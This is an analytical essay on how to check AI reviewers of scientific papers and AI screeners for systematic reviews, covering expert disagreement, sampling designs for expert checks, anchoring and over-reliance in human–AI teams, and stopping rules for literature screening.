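Differences in expertise are harder to see in the figures because they can produce agreement as well as disagreement. One scientist in the audit marked three criticisms of the same paper correct, with the comment "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure, but this critique seems reasonable." If a second scientist had given the same benefit of the doubt, the pair would have counted as agreeing. Zec and colleagues suspect something similar in their own data, where evaluators lacked the expertise to tell less common trial designs from the usual one. Judges should therefore be able to say they can't tell. Purkayastha and colleagues offered a "Not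 Enough Information" label and asked annotators how confident they were.

When experts disagree because of a gap in knowledge, it makes sense to have an adjudicator, a third person with the right expertise, examine the item and decide. Purkayastha and colleagues gave this job to a senior postdoctoral researcher. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms reported on social media, the two annotators settled their differences by consensus. Neither study tested whether another adjudicator or another discussion would have produced the same final labels. *Move Fast and Mend Things* does publish the level of agreement before discussion, which is essential because the final labels don't show which items were contested.

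Adjudication is much less useful when experts disagree about what matters. Two scientists may both accept that a paper should report another control experiment, while one considers it essential and the other a refinement. A third scientist can break the tie, but only by adding another opinion. In the audit, the scientists gave different significance ratings to 298 of the 743 items that both considered correct. The published counts imply that 193 of these splits were between "significant" and "marginally significant". In the other 105, one scientist thought the item should be removed from the review and the other wanted to keep it. Carelessness or vague wording must explain some of these splits, but probably not all of them.

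Kim, Yoon and colleagues kept both scientists' verdicts in their main analysis, so a contested item counts partly for and partly against its reviewer. Their benchmark, built from the audit, includes only human criticisms that both scientists rated correct, significant and sufficiently evidenced. That makes the points an AI reviewer has to find less open to dispute, but the benchmark gives it no credit for raising a human criticism that only one scientist considered significant.

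### What this means for ranking reviewers

A ranking of reviewers can still be useful when experts often disagree about which criticisms are significant. Suppose that 70% of one reviewer's criticisms are significant and 50% of another's, and that experts misjudge one criticism in five at random. The experts would then rate 62% and 50% as significant. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12, but the order stays the same and will still be detectable with enough papers. In the audit, the scientists agreed about equally often on the significance of human and AI items, so there is no sign that the ratings were much noisier for one group of items than for the other.

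The bigger risk is that some experts are consistently stricter than others. The audit's main comparison of reviewers counts only items that are correct, significant at the highest level and sufficiently evidenced, but readers can use its published counts to calculate a more lenient version that also includes marginally significant ones.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, at least marginally significant, sufficient evidence | Correct, significant, sufficient evidence |
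|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 93.6% | 73.5% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.9% | 78.1% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.6% | 75.6% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82.6% | 70.7% | 51.3% |

The top-rated human reviewers lead all three AI systems on correctness alone but come last under the strict measure. Under the lenient measure, GPT-5.2 leads them by 4.6 points, down from 10.8 under the strict one, and Gemini falls from slightly ahead of them to slightly behind. These figures are shares of all the scientists' judgments, and the smaller gaps were not tested to see whether they are more than noise. But the AI systems' standing depends on the same boundary that the scientists disagreed about 193 times.

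Whether an AI reviewer beats the best human reviewer therefore depends partly on how much weight significance is given. GPT-5.2's lead holds under both versions, so it's the safest of the three. A single paper is too little evidence for ranking reviewers this way, since an AI review in the audit contained about four items and another scientist could easily have rated one or two of them differently. Ranking the reviewers twice on the 27 shared papers, once with each scientist's verdicts, would show whether the order stays the same.

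## How should scarce expert time be spent?

The audit by Kim, Yoon and colleagues took 469 hours. The 45 scientists wrote 109 meta-reviews of 82 papers, so each meta-review took about 4.3 hours. They judged 2,960 items once and 908 of those a second time, for a total of 3,868 judgments at about 7 minutes each. Elsewhere in the paper, Kim, Yoon and colleagues put the average at about three hours per paper, which would mean 327 hours for the 109 meta-reviews and 5 minutes per judgment. The two figures are hard to reconcile, so the actual time is uncertain by about a third.

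The seven minutes per judgment also includes a share of the time spent reading the paper, so it doesn't show how long one more judgment would take. The manuscripts averaged 8,820 words, and most had supplementary files and code. The first item on a paper may take an hour or more, and the next only a few minutes.

The audit's 469 hours of expert time would cost about $7,000 at $15 an hour, the rate experts earned in *ExpertQA* (2023) before bonuses. Those experts had a formal education in their field and at least three years' work in it, and they spent an average of 13.83 minutes on each question and answer. But 23 of the audit's 45 scientists were faculty members, and at $100 an hour the bill would be $46,900. Finding the scientists was probably harder than paying them would have been. Kim, Yoon and colleagues recruited by cold email between September 2025 and April 2026, let candidates pick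 papers they felt qualified to judge, and gave each at least a month.

### More papers, more items or more judges

Criticisms of the same paper tend to receive similar verdicts. A badly flawed paper gives every reviewer something real to complain about, and a strict scientist marks down all the reviews of a paper. Thirty-six items from one paper therefore carry less information about reviewers in general than one item from each of 36 papers. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

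$$1 + (m - 1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of items per paper and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation that lies between papers. The audit had about 36 items per paper, and Kim, Yoon and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.25 for correctness. The design effect is then 1 + 35 × 0.25 = 9.75, so for estimating one overall rate, the 2,960 items are worth only about 300 independent ones.

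This is too pessimistic, because the 0.25 is a correlation between unseen scores that a model gives the items on a continuous (log-odds) scale. The scientists only said "correct" or "incorrect", which hides part of the similarity. If 88% of verdicts are "correct" and the papers' scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.25 between scores becomes about 0.11 between verdicts. The design effect then falls to about 5, and the audit gives about as much information as 600 independent items.

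| Items judged per paper | Independent items each paper is worth, ρ = 0.25 | The same, ρ = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 36 | 3.7 | 7.4 |

Each additional item judged on the same paper quickly adds less information, but skipping items doesn't save the time spent reading the paper. If a scientist needs two hours to read a paper and about 4 minutes to judge each item, the total matches the audit's 4.3 hours per paper. In 469 hours, scientists could then judge every item on 109 papers, or ten random items on each of 177. The second plan is equivalent to having about 36% more independent items if the correlation between items on the same paper is 0.25, but only 10% more if it is 0.11. That gain is modest given the need to find 68 more papers and a specialist for each. Kim, Yoon and colleagues also needed complete sets of reviews for other purposes,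 such as picking each paper's best human reviewer.

Comparing reviewers within the same paper removes much of the design effect. If a paper is easy to criticize or its judge is generous, all its reviewers benefit, and subtracting one reviewer's score from another's largely cancels that advantage. Kim, Yoon and colleagues made their main comparisons this way. GPT-5.2's share of fully positive items (correct, significant at the highest level and sufficiently evidenced) was 11.6 percentage points higher than the top-rated human's, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0 to 20.3. The interval is still wide because GPT-5.2 did better on some papers than on others and each of its reviews had only about four items. Halving the interval's width would take roughly four times as many papers and, at the same number of hours per paper, almost 1,900 hours.

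The remaining option is to have more scientists judge each item. Suppose scientists give $N$ verdicts in total, $k$ on each item, so that they cover $N/k$ items. If the items are independent, the variance of the average verdict is

$$\frac{k\,\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judges}}}{N},$$

where the first variance describes real differences between items and the second describes disagreement about the same item. Raising $k$ makes the first term larger and leaves the second unchanged. For estimating an average, then, a verdict on a new item is worth more than a second verdict on an old one.

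Studies of how to evaluate machine-written text mostly support this. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating $n$ documents once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) also favours single judgments, but warns that a study's power to detect differences drops sharply when only a few people do all the judging. The audit did well on this point because its scientists wrote only 2.4 meta-reviews each on average.

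The rule has exceptions. In simulations for *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), more items were better for counting how often one model beat another, but more ratings per item were better for measuring how far a model's scores were from human ones. This is probably because a distance from the average human score is only as reliable as that average. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item in a toxicity dataset rose from 9 to 20 under a model in which separate groups of people rated separate batches. The audit has a similar structure, because each scientist judged only a few papers. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) also recommends more raters per item, after finding that a common design with three raters and 100 items misses all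 but large differences, but that advice seems to be about making studies bigger rather than dividing a fixed budget.

Some second verdicts are necessary, though, because they are the only way to measure disagreement. In the audit, second verdicts required 27 extra meta-reviews, which took about 116 hours. Judging most papers once and about a third twice was a sensible compromise, but judging fewer papers twice might have been enough.

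### How specialized do the judges have to be?

Using less specialized judges would relieve the shortage if their labels were good enough. *CODA-19* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest comparison. A biomedical expert, a computer scientist and 248 online workers divided abstracts of coronavirus papers into background, purpose, method, findings and other text. The workers had first watched a five-minute video and completed a tutorial. Nine workers labelled each abstract, and the majority decided. Both experts labelled the same 129 abstracts, so either expert can serve as the reference.

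| Labels being tested | Reference | Accuracy | Precision for "purpose" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | Biomedical expert | 82.2% | 43% |
| Computer scientist | Biomedical expert | 85.0% | 42% |
| Crowd | Computer scientist | 82.1% | 70% |

The crowd labelled passages almost as well as the computer scientist, who came from another field. But when either labelled a passage as the paper's purpose, the biomedical expert usually disagreed. A project that used the computer scientist to check the crowd would have missed most of these disagreements. Such checks are common, according to *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024), because specialists often can't label large datasets quickly.

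The crowd wasn't obviously cheaper either. Each worker earned about $0.30 per abstract, but with nine workers and the platform's fee, each abstract cost $3.21. The computer scientist took 50.8 seconds per abstract in a trial of ten, so Huang and colleagues could have paid one such scientist about $227 an hour for the same cost per abstract. The crowd's advantage was speed. It finished 10,966 abstracts in ten days, while one scientist would have needed about 155 hours of uninterrupted labelling.

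Non-experts don't necessarily work faster than experts. In *LLMs Accelerate Annotation for Medical Information Extraction* (2023), a first round of labelling took non-experts 18.67 minutes on average and experts 16.17, and the quality of the labels depended strongly on expertise. When non-experts aren't faster, using them saves money only if they are paid less, which isn't always the case. For *MSciNLI* (2024), a dataset about how sentences in scientific papers relate to each other, annotators with and without a background in the relevant science both earned $0.60 per sample.

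The gap between crowds and experts seems to widen on harder tasks. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) notes that some earlier studies found crowds equal to experts on tasks so easy that a program could learn them from 300 examples. Training matters too. In *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a systematic review, trained volunteers screened 10,198 records and found 109 of the 123 eligible studies. The reviewers blamed the misses partly on unusually complex inclusion rules and partly on a training module with only five practice records.

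More expertise can't fix a badly defined task. For *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled 90 astronomy items from abstracts alone. They agreed on only 41–44% of the labels (kappa 0.17). The proposed remedy is to use fewer labels, define them by conditions people can check, and measure human agreement before scoring any AI judge. These changes seem a better first step than hiring more astronomers.

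Judging a criticism of a paper is harder than labelling an abstract, and part of it requires a specialist. In the audit, one of GPT-5.2's criticisms was that a particle physics paper didn't include enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. A specialist replied that this was true but irrelevant, because researchers at CERN keep such information internally and nobody expects them to publish it. An outsider would probably have called the criticism correct and significant. Misunderstanding a field's norms was the weakness scientists raised most often in their comments on AI reviews, appearing in 54 of 260 comments.

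Another 37 comments were about AI reviewers saying something was missing when it was in the paper. A careful graduate student could catch many of these errors by searching the manuscript. Specialists could then concentrate on whether the remaining criticisms matter in their field. Kim, Yoon and colleagues didn't test this division of labour, but it would be easy to test on items that specialists have already judged.

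### Which items should experts see?

When experts can check only some of an AI reviewer's criticisms, checking a random sample shows how often the reviewer is wrong overall, but most of the criticisms they check will be fine. To find more errors, editors can use AI meta-reviewers, which judge criticisms by the experts' criteria, and send experts the criticisms on which the meta-reviewers disagree.

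Suppose an AI reviewer has written 1,000 criticisms, and the experts have time for 100 checks. The AI meta-reviewers disagree about 100 of the criticisms, of which 40 are wrong. They agree about the other 900, of which 72 are wrong, so the true error rate is 11.2%.

| Items checked | Errors found, on average | Share wrong among checked items | Estimate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 11 | 11% | 11% |
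| The 100 disagreements | 40 | 40% | None |
| 50 random disagreements and 50 random others | 24 | 24% | 11% after reweighting |

Checking only the disagreements finds the most errors, but the 40% applies only to unusually doubtful items. This approach also misses 72 of the 112 errors, which are in items nobody checks. This is a realistic danger because AI judges can share mistakes. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, the models agreed with one another far more than with any human.

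The mixed sample can be used to estimate the total number of errors because every item had a known chance of selection. Experts checked half of the disagreements, so each error found there counts as two. They checked one in 18 of the other items, so each error found there counts as 18. The estimate is 20 × 2 + 4 × 18 = 112 errors, which matches the true total. It is slightly less precise than an estimate from a random sample (a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, compared with 3.2), but the experts find twice as many errors as they would with a random sample. This weighting doesn't work if some items had no chance of selection, or if nobody recorded the chances.

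High stakes are a separate reason to check an item. One scientist in the audit reported that an AI reviewer had found a problem in a paper's code that, if real, would overturn all the paper's claims about its wireless system. An editor should have a specialist examine that criticism even if every AI meta-reviewer accepts it. But the error rate among such criticisms may be quite different from the rate among routine ones.

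Hand-picked samples need the same caution. Kim, Yoon and colleagues tested an AI judge that decides whether two criticisms make the same point. They assembled 164 test pairs, partly from scientists' remarks about what only one reviewer had noticed. In that set, 43% of the pairs matched, but they estimate that only about 5% of all pairs of one human and one AI criticism do. They used the set to measure the judge's error rates and correct its counts, which works only if those rates are the same on ordinary pairs.

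Selective rechecking can also distort an error rate. Among the audit items that two scientists judged, 11% of individual verdicts were "incorrect", but both scientists rejected only 4% of the items. If a journal asked for a second opinion only on criticisms the first specialist rejected, and let the second specialist decide, the AI reviewer's apparent error rate would fall from about 11% to 4%. Any false criticisms the first specialist accepted would stay in the review.

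## Does working beside an AI system make experts better or worse judges?

An AI system can point out a flaw that an expert missed, but it can also lead the expert into a mistake. One danger is anchoring, in which a suggestion seen first influences later judgment. A scientist who sees an AI verdict of "correct" before reading the manuscript may look mainly for passages that support it. Another danger is over-reliance, or accepting the system's answers without checking them enough. Even experts who have already formed their own view can over-rely on the system if they give up that view too easily.

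### Who judges first?

Suppose an expert and an AI meta-reviewer separately judge whether 100 criticisms of a paper are correct. The expert judges 80 correctly and the AI 90, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| | Expert right | Expert wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| AI wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If the expert judges all 100 criticisms before seeing the AI's verdicts, the two disagree on 26, which the expert can then reconsider. An expert who accepts the AI's answer in 12 of the 18 cases where it is right, and in 2 of the 8 where it is wrong, goes from 80 correct judgments to 90. This order protects the first judgment from anchoring and still lets the expert catch missed errors. It also leaves a record of both judgments, so anyone with reference labels can count the useful and the harmful changes of mind. However, it takes more time, because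 the expert has to judge every criticism in full and then revisit 26.

More generally, if the expert is right with probability $h$ and the AI with probability $a$, seeing the AI's answers changes the expert's accuracy by

$$a(1-h)\,s - h(1-a)\,t,$$

where $s$ is how often the expert switches to the AI's answer when only the AI is right, and $t$ is how often the expert switches when only the AI is wrong. In the example this is $0.18s - 0.08t$, so even an expert who can't tell good suggestions from bad ones gains by switching. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, it would be $0.12s - 0.32t$, and the expert would need to accept right suggestions at least 2.7 times as readily as wrong ones just to break even.

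In the opposite order, the AI goes first and the expert revises its output. This saves the most time because the expert doesn't start from scratch, but it gives no protection against anchoring. An expert who approves everything ends up with the AI's accuracy, which is 90% in the example and would be 60% with the weaker system. The editor then thinks two judges have checked each criticism when only one has. The expert may also focus on what the AI wrote and miss a flaw it didn't raise. Because nobody recorded what the expert would have thought without the AI, measuring the harm requires a comparison group.

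If the expert and the AI judge the criticisms without seeing each other's verdicts, neither can anchor the other, and a second expert only has to settle the 26 disagreements. If the second expert is right about 90% of them, the final verdicts are right about 95 times in 100. This takes a second expert's time on a quarter of the criticisms. The second expert never sees the two criticisms that both judges got wrong, and if the first expert had made all ten of the AI's mistakes, ten wrong verdicts would be accepted without further review. The second expert should also not know which verdict came from the AI, because knowing may anchor their decision. Systematic reviewers have long used this arrangement with two human screeners.

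### Feedback after the review is written

In the ICLR 2025 experiment, reviewers wrote and submitted each review before an AI system commented on it. About an hour later, the system posted comments that only they and the program chairs could see. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* that the system could ask reviewers to make a vague remark more specific, point them to a part of the paper that might already answer their question, or suggest that they rephrase something unprofessional. They designed it not to add new criticisms. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews.

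Thakkar and colleagues randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of a paper's reviews would receive feedback. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. Only 18,946 reviews actually received feedback. Another 2,692 didn't need any, according to the system, and for 829 the feedback failed automatic checks. (The paper puts these exceptions at under 8% of the selected reviews, but that is their share of all reviews. They make up 16% of the selected ones.)

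The feedback came from a chain of five language-model steps, all using Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two models independently proposed comments on the review, a third merged their lists, a fourth removed inaccurate or nitpicking comments, and a fifth formatted the rest. Language models then ran four tests on the result:

- Was the feedback constructive?
- Did it address the reviewer?
- Did it add something to what the reviewer had written?
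- Was the format right?

If the feedback failed, the system started over, and after a second failure it posted nothing. The four tests did not cover whether the feedback was true, which was left to the fourth model in the chain. The whole process took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review, or roughly $11,000 for the selected reviews, which is very cheap compared with expert time.

The feedback clearly led reviewers to revise. Of those who received it, 26.6% changed their text noticeably after the first hour, compared with only 9.4% of the control group. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the 26.6% leaves out reviews that were selected for feedback but received none, many of which were already well written. Even if none of those reviewers had revised, the rate for the whole feedback group would be 22.4%, still 13 percentage points above the control group.

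Randomly assigning reviewers to the feedback group made their reviews 14 words longer on average than those in the other group. The best-known figure, 80 words, is the average added by reviewers who revised after receiving feedback. It overstates the effect because those reviewers chose to revise and tended to have submitted early. Authors' replies were 6% longer in the feedback group, and reviewers' answers to them were 5.5% longer. Feedback had no significant effect on the average change in scores or on the share of papers accepted.

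In a blinded comparison, two AI researchers found the revised reviews more informative in 89 of 100 cases. However, Thakkar and colleagues had picked these cases from reviewers who received three or four comments and acted on more than 60% of them. The result describes people who took most of the advice, whereas most recipients didn't revise at all. The judges may also have favored longer reviews, and the paper cites research in which people rating peer reviews were highly susceptible to this bias. If the judges had also compared revisions from the control group, the study would have shown how much reviews improve when people simply return to them.

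Nobody measured whether the revised criticisms were more often correct, and one published example shows why that matters. A reviewer had complained that a paper considered few visual tasks other than classification. The system suggested asking how the method might be adapted to those tasks and what challenges would arise, and it gave two sample questions. The reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. A blinded judge would probably prefer the revised comment because it is more specific and gives the paper's authors something to answer. But it contains no more of the reviewer's own expertise than the original did, and the paper's authors can't tell that a language model wrote the questions. Writing the complaint before seeing the system's suggestions protected it from anchoring, but didn't protect the questions the reviewer added afterward.

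In another example, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed out that the paper appeared to report results for Llama 2, and the reviewer then asked about Llama 3 instead. The feedback made the review more accurate by removing a question that the paper already answered. Such corrections were rare because Thakkar and colleagues didn't want the system to tell reviewers they had misread a paper unless it was certain and could quote the passage. This was sensible because a mistaken correction could persuade a reviewer to drop a valid criticism. But it means the experiment mostly tested whether AI can help reviewers express their criticisms better. Specialists could test whether the feedback also made the criticisms more accurate by judging a random sample from both groups, as they did in Kim, Yoon and colleagues' audit.

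### Teams with and without ChatGPT

The best experiment on finding errors comes from the Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who recheck published social science. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events between February and November 2024. Each team received a published paper with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results by running the original code, look for coding errors, and propose two robustness checks (extra analyses that test whether a conclusion depends on particular choices of method).

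Human-only teams couldn't use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and had promised not to read the paper, code or data themselves. This last condition is an extreme version of letting the AI go first, because the teams had almost nothing to check ChatGPT's answers against.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
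| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them, if successful | 82 min | 93 min | 180 min |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

A major error is one that could in theory affect the paper's claims, such as a mistake in constructing a main variable. Human-only teams found more than twice as many of these as AI-assisted teams. The other differences in the table were small enough to be due to chance, so ChatGPT didn't save the assisted teams any measurable time.

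One possible reason is that bad suggestions are easier to notice in some tasks than in others. If ChatGPT proposes a faulty way to run the code, the team finds out when the program crashes or produces the wrong number. If ChatGPT overlooks an incorrectly merged dataset, no error appears, so a team that trusts ChatGPT's reading of the code has no reason to look again. Scientific reviewing is mostly like the second task, because false or missing criticisms don't produce a visible error either.

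The evidence that human-only teams found more major errors is weaker than the averages suggest. The unadjusted difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), though it is clearer after adjusting for factors such as the event and the team's skills (p = 0.006). The organisers had also picked papers in which they already knew of some errors, and the result for those errors is much weaker. Teams missed 85% of them on average, and the assisted teams' miss rate was only 4 percentage points higher than the human-only teams' (95% confidence interval from 5 points lower to 14 points higher). The human-only teams' lead was also concentrated among those using the statistics program Stata. Teams using Stata worked on different papers from teams using R, so the software may not be the reason.

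The error counts also changed between versions. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same 103 teams, showed assisted teams finding fewer minor errors than human-only teams (0.94 against 1.42 per team). In the 2026 version, they found more. Multiplying the averages by the number of teams shows that the total number of errors credited to assisted teams rose from 55 to 75, while the total for human-only teams fell from 92 to 89. Deciding what counts as an error, and how serious it is, takes judgment. The lead in major errors appears in both versions, which makes it the most trustworthy of the error results.

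All these figures are for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The AI-led teams' 37% is now mainly of historical interest, and Brodeur and colleagues call it a lower bound on what AI could do. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about newer systems, which can write and run code themselves. But it covers AI checking without a person present, so it doesn't tell us whether people who use these systems now find more major errors than people who don't. A better system makes fewer harmful suggestions, but experts who get used to it being right may check it less.

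### Was it over-reliance?

The two versions of the paper give conflicting evidence for over-reliance, the obvious explanation for the assisted teams' missed errors. In the 2025 version, assisted teams that sent ChatGPT fewer prompts found more errors of both kinds, and Brodeur and colleagues suggested that some of the others had relied on it too much. In the 2026 version, those that sent fewer prompts found fewer errors. None of the 2026 differences is significant at the 5% level, and teams chose how much to use ChatGPT, so weaker teams might have turned to it more often or given up on it sooner. The number of prompts is also a poor measure of trust, because a team that questions every answer sends more prompts than one that accepts the first.

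Other explanations are at least as plausible. Writing prompts takes time away from reading code. Brodeur and colleagues also suggest that researchers with a professional stake in careful checking may have tried harder when they had no AI, while those with ChatGPT may have left part of the responsibility to it. In focus groups in 2025, members of assisted teams said they had given ChatGPT small jobs, such as locating files and writing routine code, and kept control of the ideas. That doesn't sound like blind trust, but only 11 of them took part, and they already knew the main results.

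The AI-led teams failed mostly by missing errors. They didn't report significantly more false errors than human-only teams, even though some participants described ChatGPT making things up. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large increase. Teams reported 0.68 false errors on average, and the data are compatible with AI-led teams reporting up to 1.2 more than human-only teams.

Research on other kinds of decisions gives good reason to take over-reliance seriously. In their summary of this literature, Brodeur and colleagues say that people working with AI often do no better than the AI alone, and sometimes do worse because they trust it too much or too little. In the example of 100 criticisms, an expert who trusted the AI too little and ignored every suggestion would stay at 80 correct judgments, while the AI alone would get 90.

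### What might help

Brodeur and colleagues cite two studies of ways to reduce over-reliance on AI. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that "cognitive forcing functions" can help. These features interrupt quick acceptance, for example by requiring people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can also help. For scientific review, the most useful explanation is probably a quotation from the manuscript, because an expert can check it in seconds. A fluent argument without a quotation may only make a wrong verdict more convincing.

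The ICLR system had several of these safeguards. Reviewers wrote their reviews before receiving feedback, the feedback concerned their own remarks, and the system had to quote the paper before suggesting that they had misread it. But every reviewer in the feedback group had the same safeguards, so the experiment can't show which ones mattered. A third group that received AI comments on the paper before writing anything would have shown how much the order matters.

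Having experts judge every criticism before they see the AI's verdict takes a lot of time. Judgments in the audit by Kim, Yoon and colleagues took roughly seven minutes each, and at that rate 100 criticisms take almost 12 hours. It would take less time to hide the AI's verdict on a random fifth of the criticisms and show it on the rest. In the earlier example, the expert and the AI agree on 74 of 100 criticisms when both work blind. If they agreed on 95% of the criticisms where the expert saw the AI's verdict first, the extra 21 percentage points would be the effect of seeing it. Twenty hidden verdicts per expert would give only a rough estimate, so an editor would have to pool the results of several experts.

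This measures how much the AI influences experts, but not whether it improves their judgments. Measuring that requires knowing which of the AI's suggestions were wrong, and neither the ICLR experiment nor the Institute for Replication's was designed to measure how often experts accepted wrong suggestions. The Institute's experiment could still provide some evidence, because Brodeur and colleagues have published the teams' conversations with ChatGPT. Researchers could search these conversations for known errors that ChatGPT dismissed or overlooked, and count how often the team then left those errors out of its report.

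## How is AI checked when it screens the literature for systematic reviews?

Systematic reviewers had a strict checking procedure long before language models. Two people independently read every title and abstract, and each decides whether the study might belong in the review, as the most widely used guidelines recommend (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024, *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*). Reviewers then extract data by copying results and other details from each study into standard tables. Either two people do this independently, or one extracts the data and another verifies it (Gartlehner, 2024, *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*).

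An AI system can replace the second screener, much as Cochrane, the best-known producer of medical reviews, uses volunteers for some screening through Cochrane Crowd. It can also rank the abstracts so that people read the most promising ones first and stop before reading them all. Or it can fill in the extraction tables for a person to verify, which saves time but can bias that person toward the AI's answers.

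Replacing the second human screener with AI changes the old procedure least, because a person still reads every abstract. A third person can settle disagreements between the first screener and the AI, but nobody rechecks a relevant abstract that both wrongly excluded.

### Why a missed study matters more than a false inclusion

If a screener keeps an irrelevant abstract, someone later reads the full paper and excludes it, which wastes perhaps half an hour. But nobody later looks for relevant abstracts that the screener discarded.

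Missed studies do the most harm when their results differ from the rest. Suppose a review should combine ten equally large trials of a drug. Eight found that it cut deaths by 20% and two found no effect, so the average reduction is 16%. If the screening misses the two that found no effect, perhaps because their abstracts mention deaths only in passing, the review will report 20%. The reviewers will probably also be too confident in that figure, because the eight remaining trials all agree.

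A screening system therefore needs very high recall, and reviewers can accept low precision in return. Recall is harder to check than precision, because people can judge precision from the abstracts they read anyway, while the missed studies are among the many abstracts the AI excluded so that people wouldn't have to read them.

### Checking the discard pile

The obvious check is to read a random sample of the discarded abstracts. Suppose an AI system has discarded 9,000, and a person reads 300 of them and finds no relevant study. If a share $p$ of the pile is relevant, the chance of such a clean sample is about

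$$(1-p)^{300}.$$

This falls to 5% when $p$ is 0.99%, so the 95% upper bound on the share of missed studies is about 1%, or 90 of 9,000 studies. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately the same bound.

Whether 90 missed studies would be a disaster depends on how many the review has found.

| Relevant studies found | Lowest recall compatible with a clean sample of 300 | Clean sample needed to show 95% recall |
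|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% | about 5,700 |
| 100 | 53% | about 3,500 |
| 1,000 | 92% | about 500 |

For a review with 100 relevant studies, 95% recall means missing at most five. To rule out six or more missed studies among 9,000 rejected abstracts, reviewers have to read well over a third of them. Most medical reviews include far fewer than 1,000 studies, so checking a few hundred rejected abstracts can reveal that a system performs very badly, but finding no relevant studies among them can't show that it reaches 95% recall.

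The calculation also assumes that the person recognises every relevant abstract in the sample. If they overlook one in five, the upper bound on missed studies rises from 90 to about 110.

The sample used to check for missed studies also has to be random. In *Implementation of healthcare guidelines in public health*, a review of earlier reviews, the reviewers read the 50 abstracts that their software had ranked lowest. They found nothing relevant and took this as an indication that no relevant studies remained. But any missed studies are more likely to be just below the point where people stopped screening than at the bottom of the ranking. Even finding nothing in 50 random abstracts would only have ruled out that more than about 6% of the unread abstracts were relevant. The reviewers also used other stopping criteria, so the review doesn't depend on this check alone.

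### When can people stop reading?

In priority screening, software learns from each decision to keep or discard an abstract and repeatedly moves the remaining abstracts that are most likely to be relevant to the top. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, simulated this on 81 sets of records that people had already screened in full. With good ranking software, people would have found 99% of the relevant records after reading about half of a typical set. To skip the other half, they would have needed to know when they had reached 99%, which a team can't know during a real review.

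One common rule for deciding when to stop screening is to estimate the total number of relevant studies from a random sample at the start. *When to stop reviewing* gives the example of a team that finds five relevant studies in a random 100, concludes that there are about 500 among 10,000, and stops when it has found 500. But five in 100 is compatible with anything from about 160 to 1,130 relevant studies. The team never reaches its target and reads everything if there are really 400, and stops after finding only half if there are 1,000.

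A larger first sample does not make the stopping rule reliable. In *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020) calculated how the rule performs on 20,000 documents, 500 of them relevant, with a first sample of 1,000. A team aiming for 95% recall misses that target 48% of the time and saves no work 29% of the time. The team reaches the target and saves work in the remaining 23%.

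Other teams stop after a set number of irrelevant abstracts in a row, such as 50. When Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tested this rule on 21 datasets, it saved 41% of the work on average but missed the 95% target in 39% of runs. Repke and colleagues suggest one reason. In their simulations, the software often found a new cluster of relevant records after a stretch of irrelevant ones, and a team using this rule will often stop during that stretch.

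Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's own rule applies the reasoning behind the discard-pile check. At some point, the team stops following the ranking and reads the remaining $N$ abstracts in random order. Say it had found $r$ relevant studies before the switch and has found $k$ more among the $n$ abstracts read since. For a recall target $\tau$, the smallest number of relevant abstracts in the remainder that would mean the team is still short of its target is

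$$K = \left\lfloor \frac{r+k}{\tau} - r + 1 \right\rfloor .$$

The team then calculates the probability of finding $k$ or fewer relevant abstracts in a random sample of $n$ if $K$ of the $N$ abstracts were relevant. When this probability drops below 5%, the team can stop screening. With 100 studies found, a 95% target and no relevant abstracts in the sample, $K$ is 6, which gives the 3,500 abstracts in the table above.

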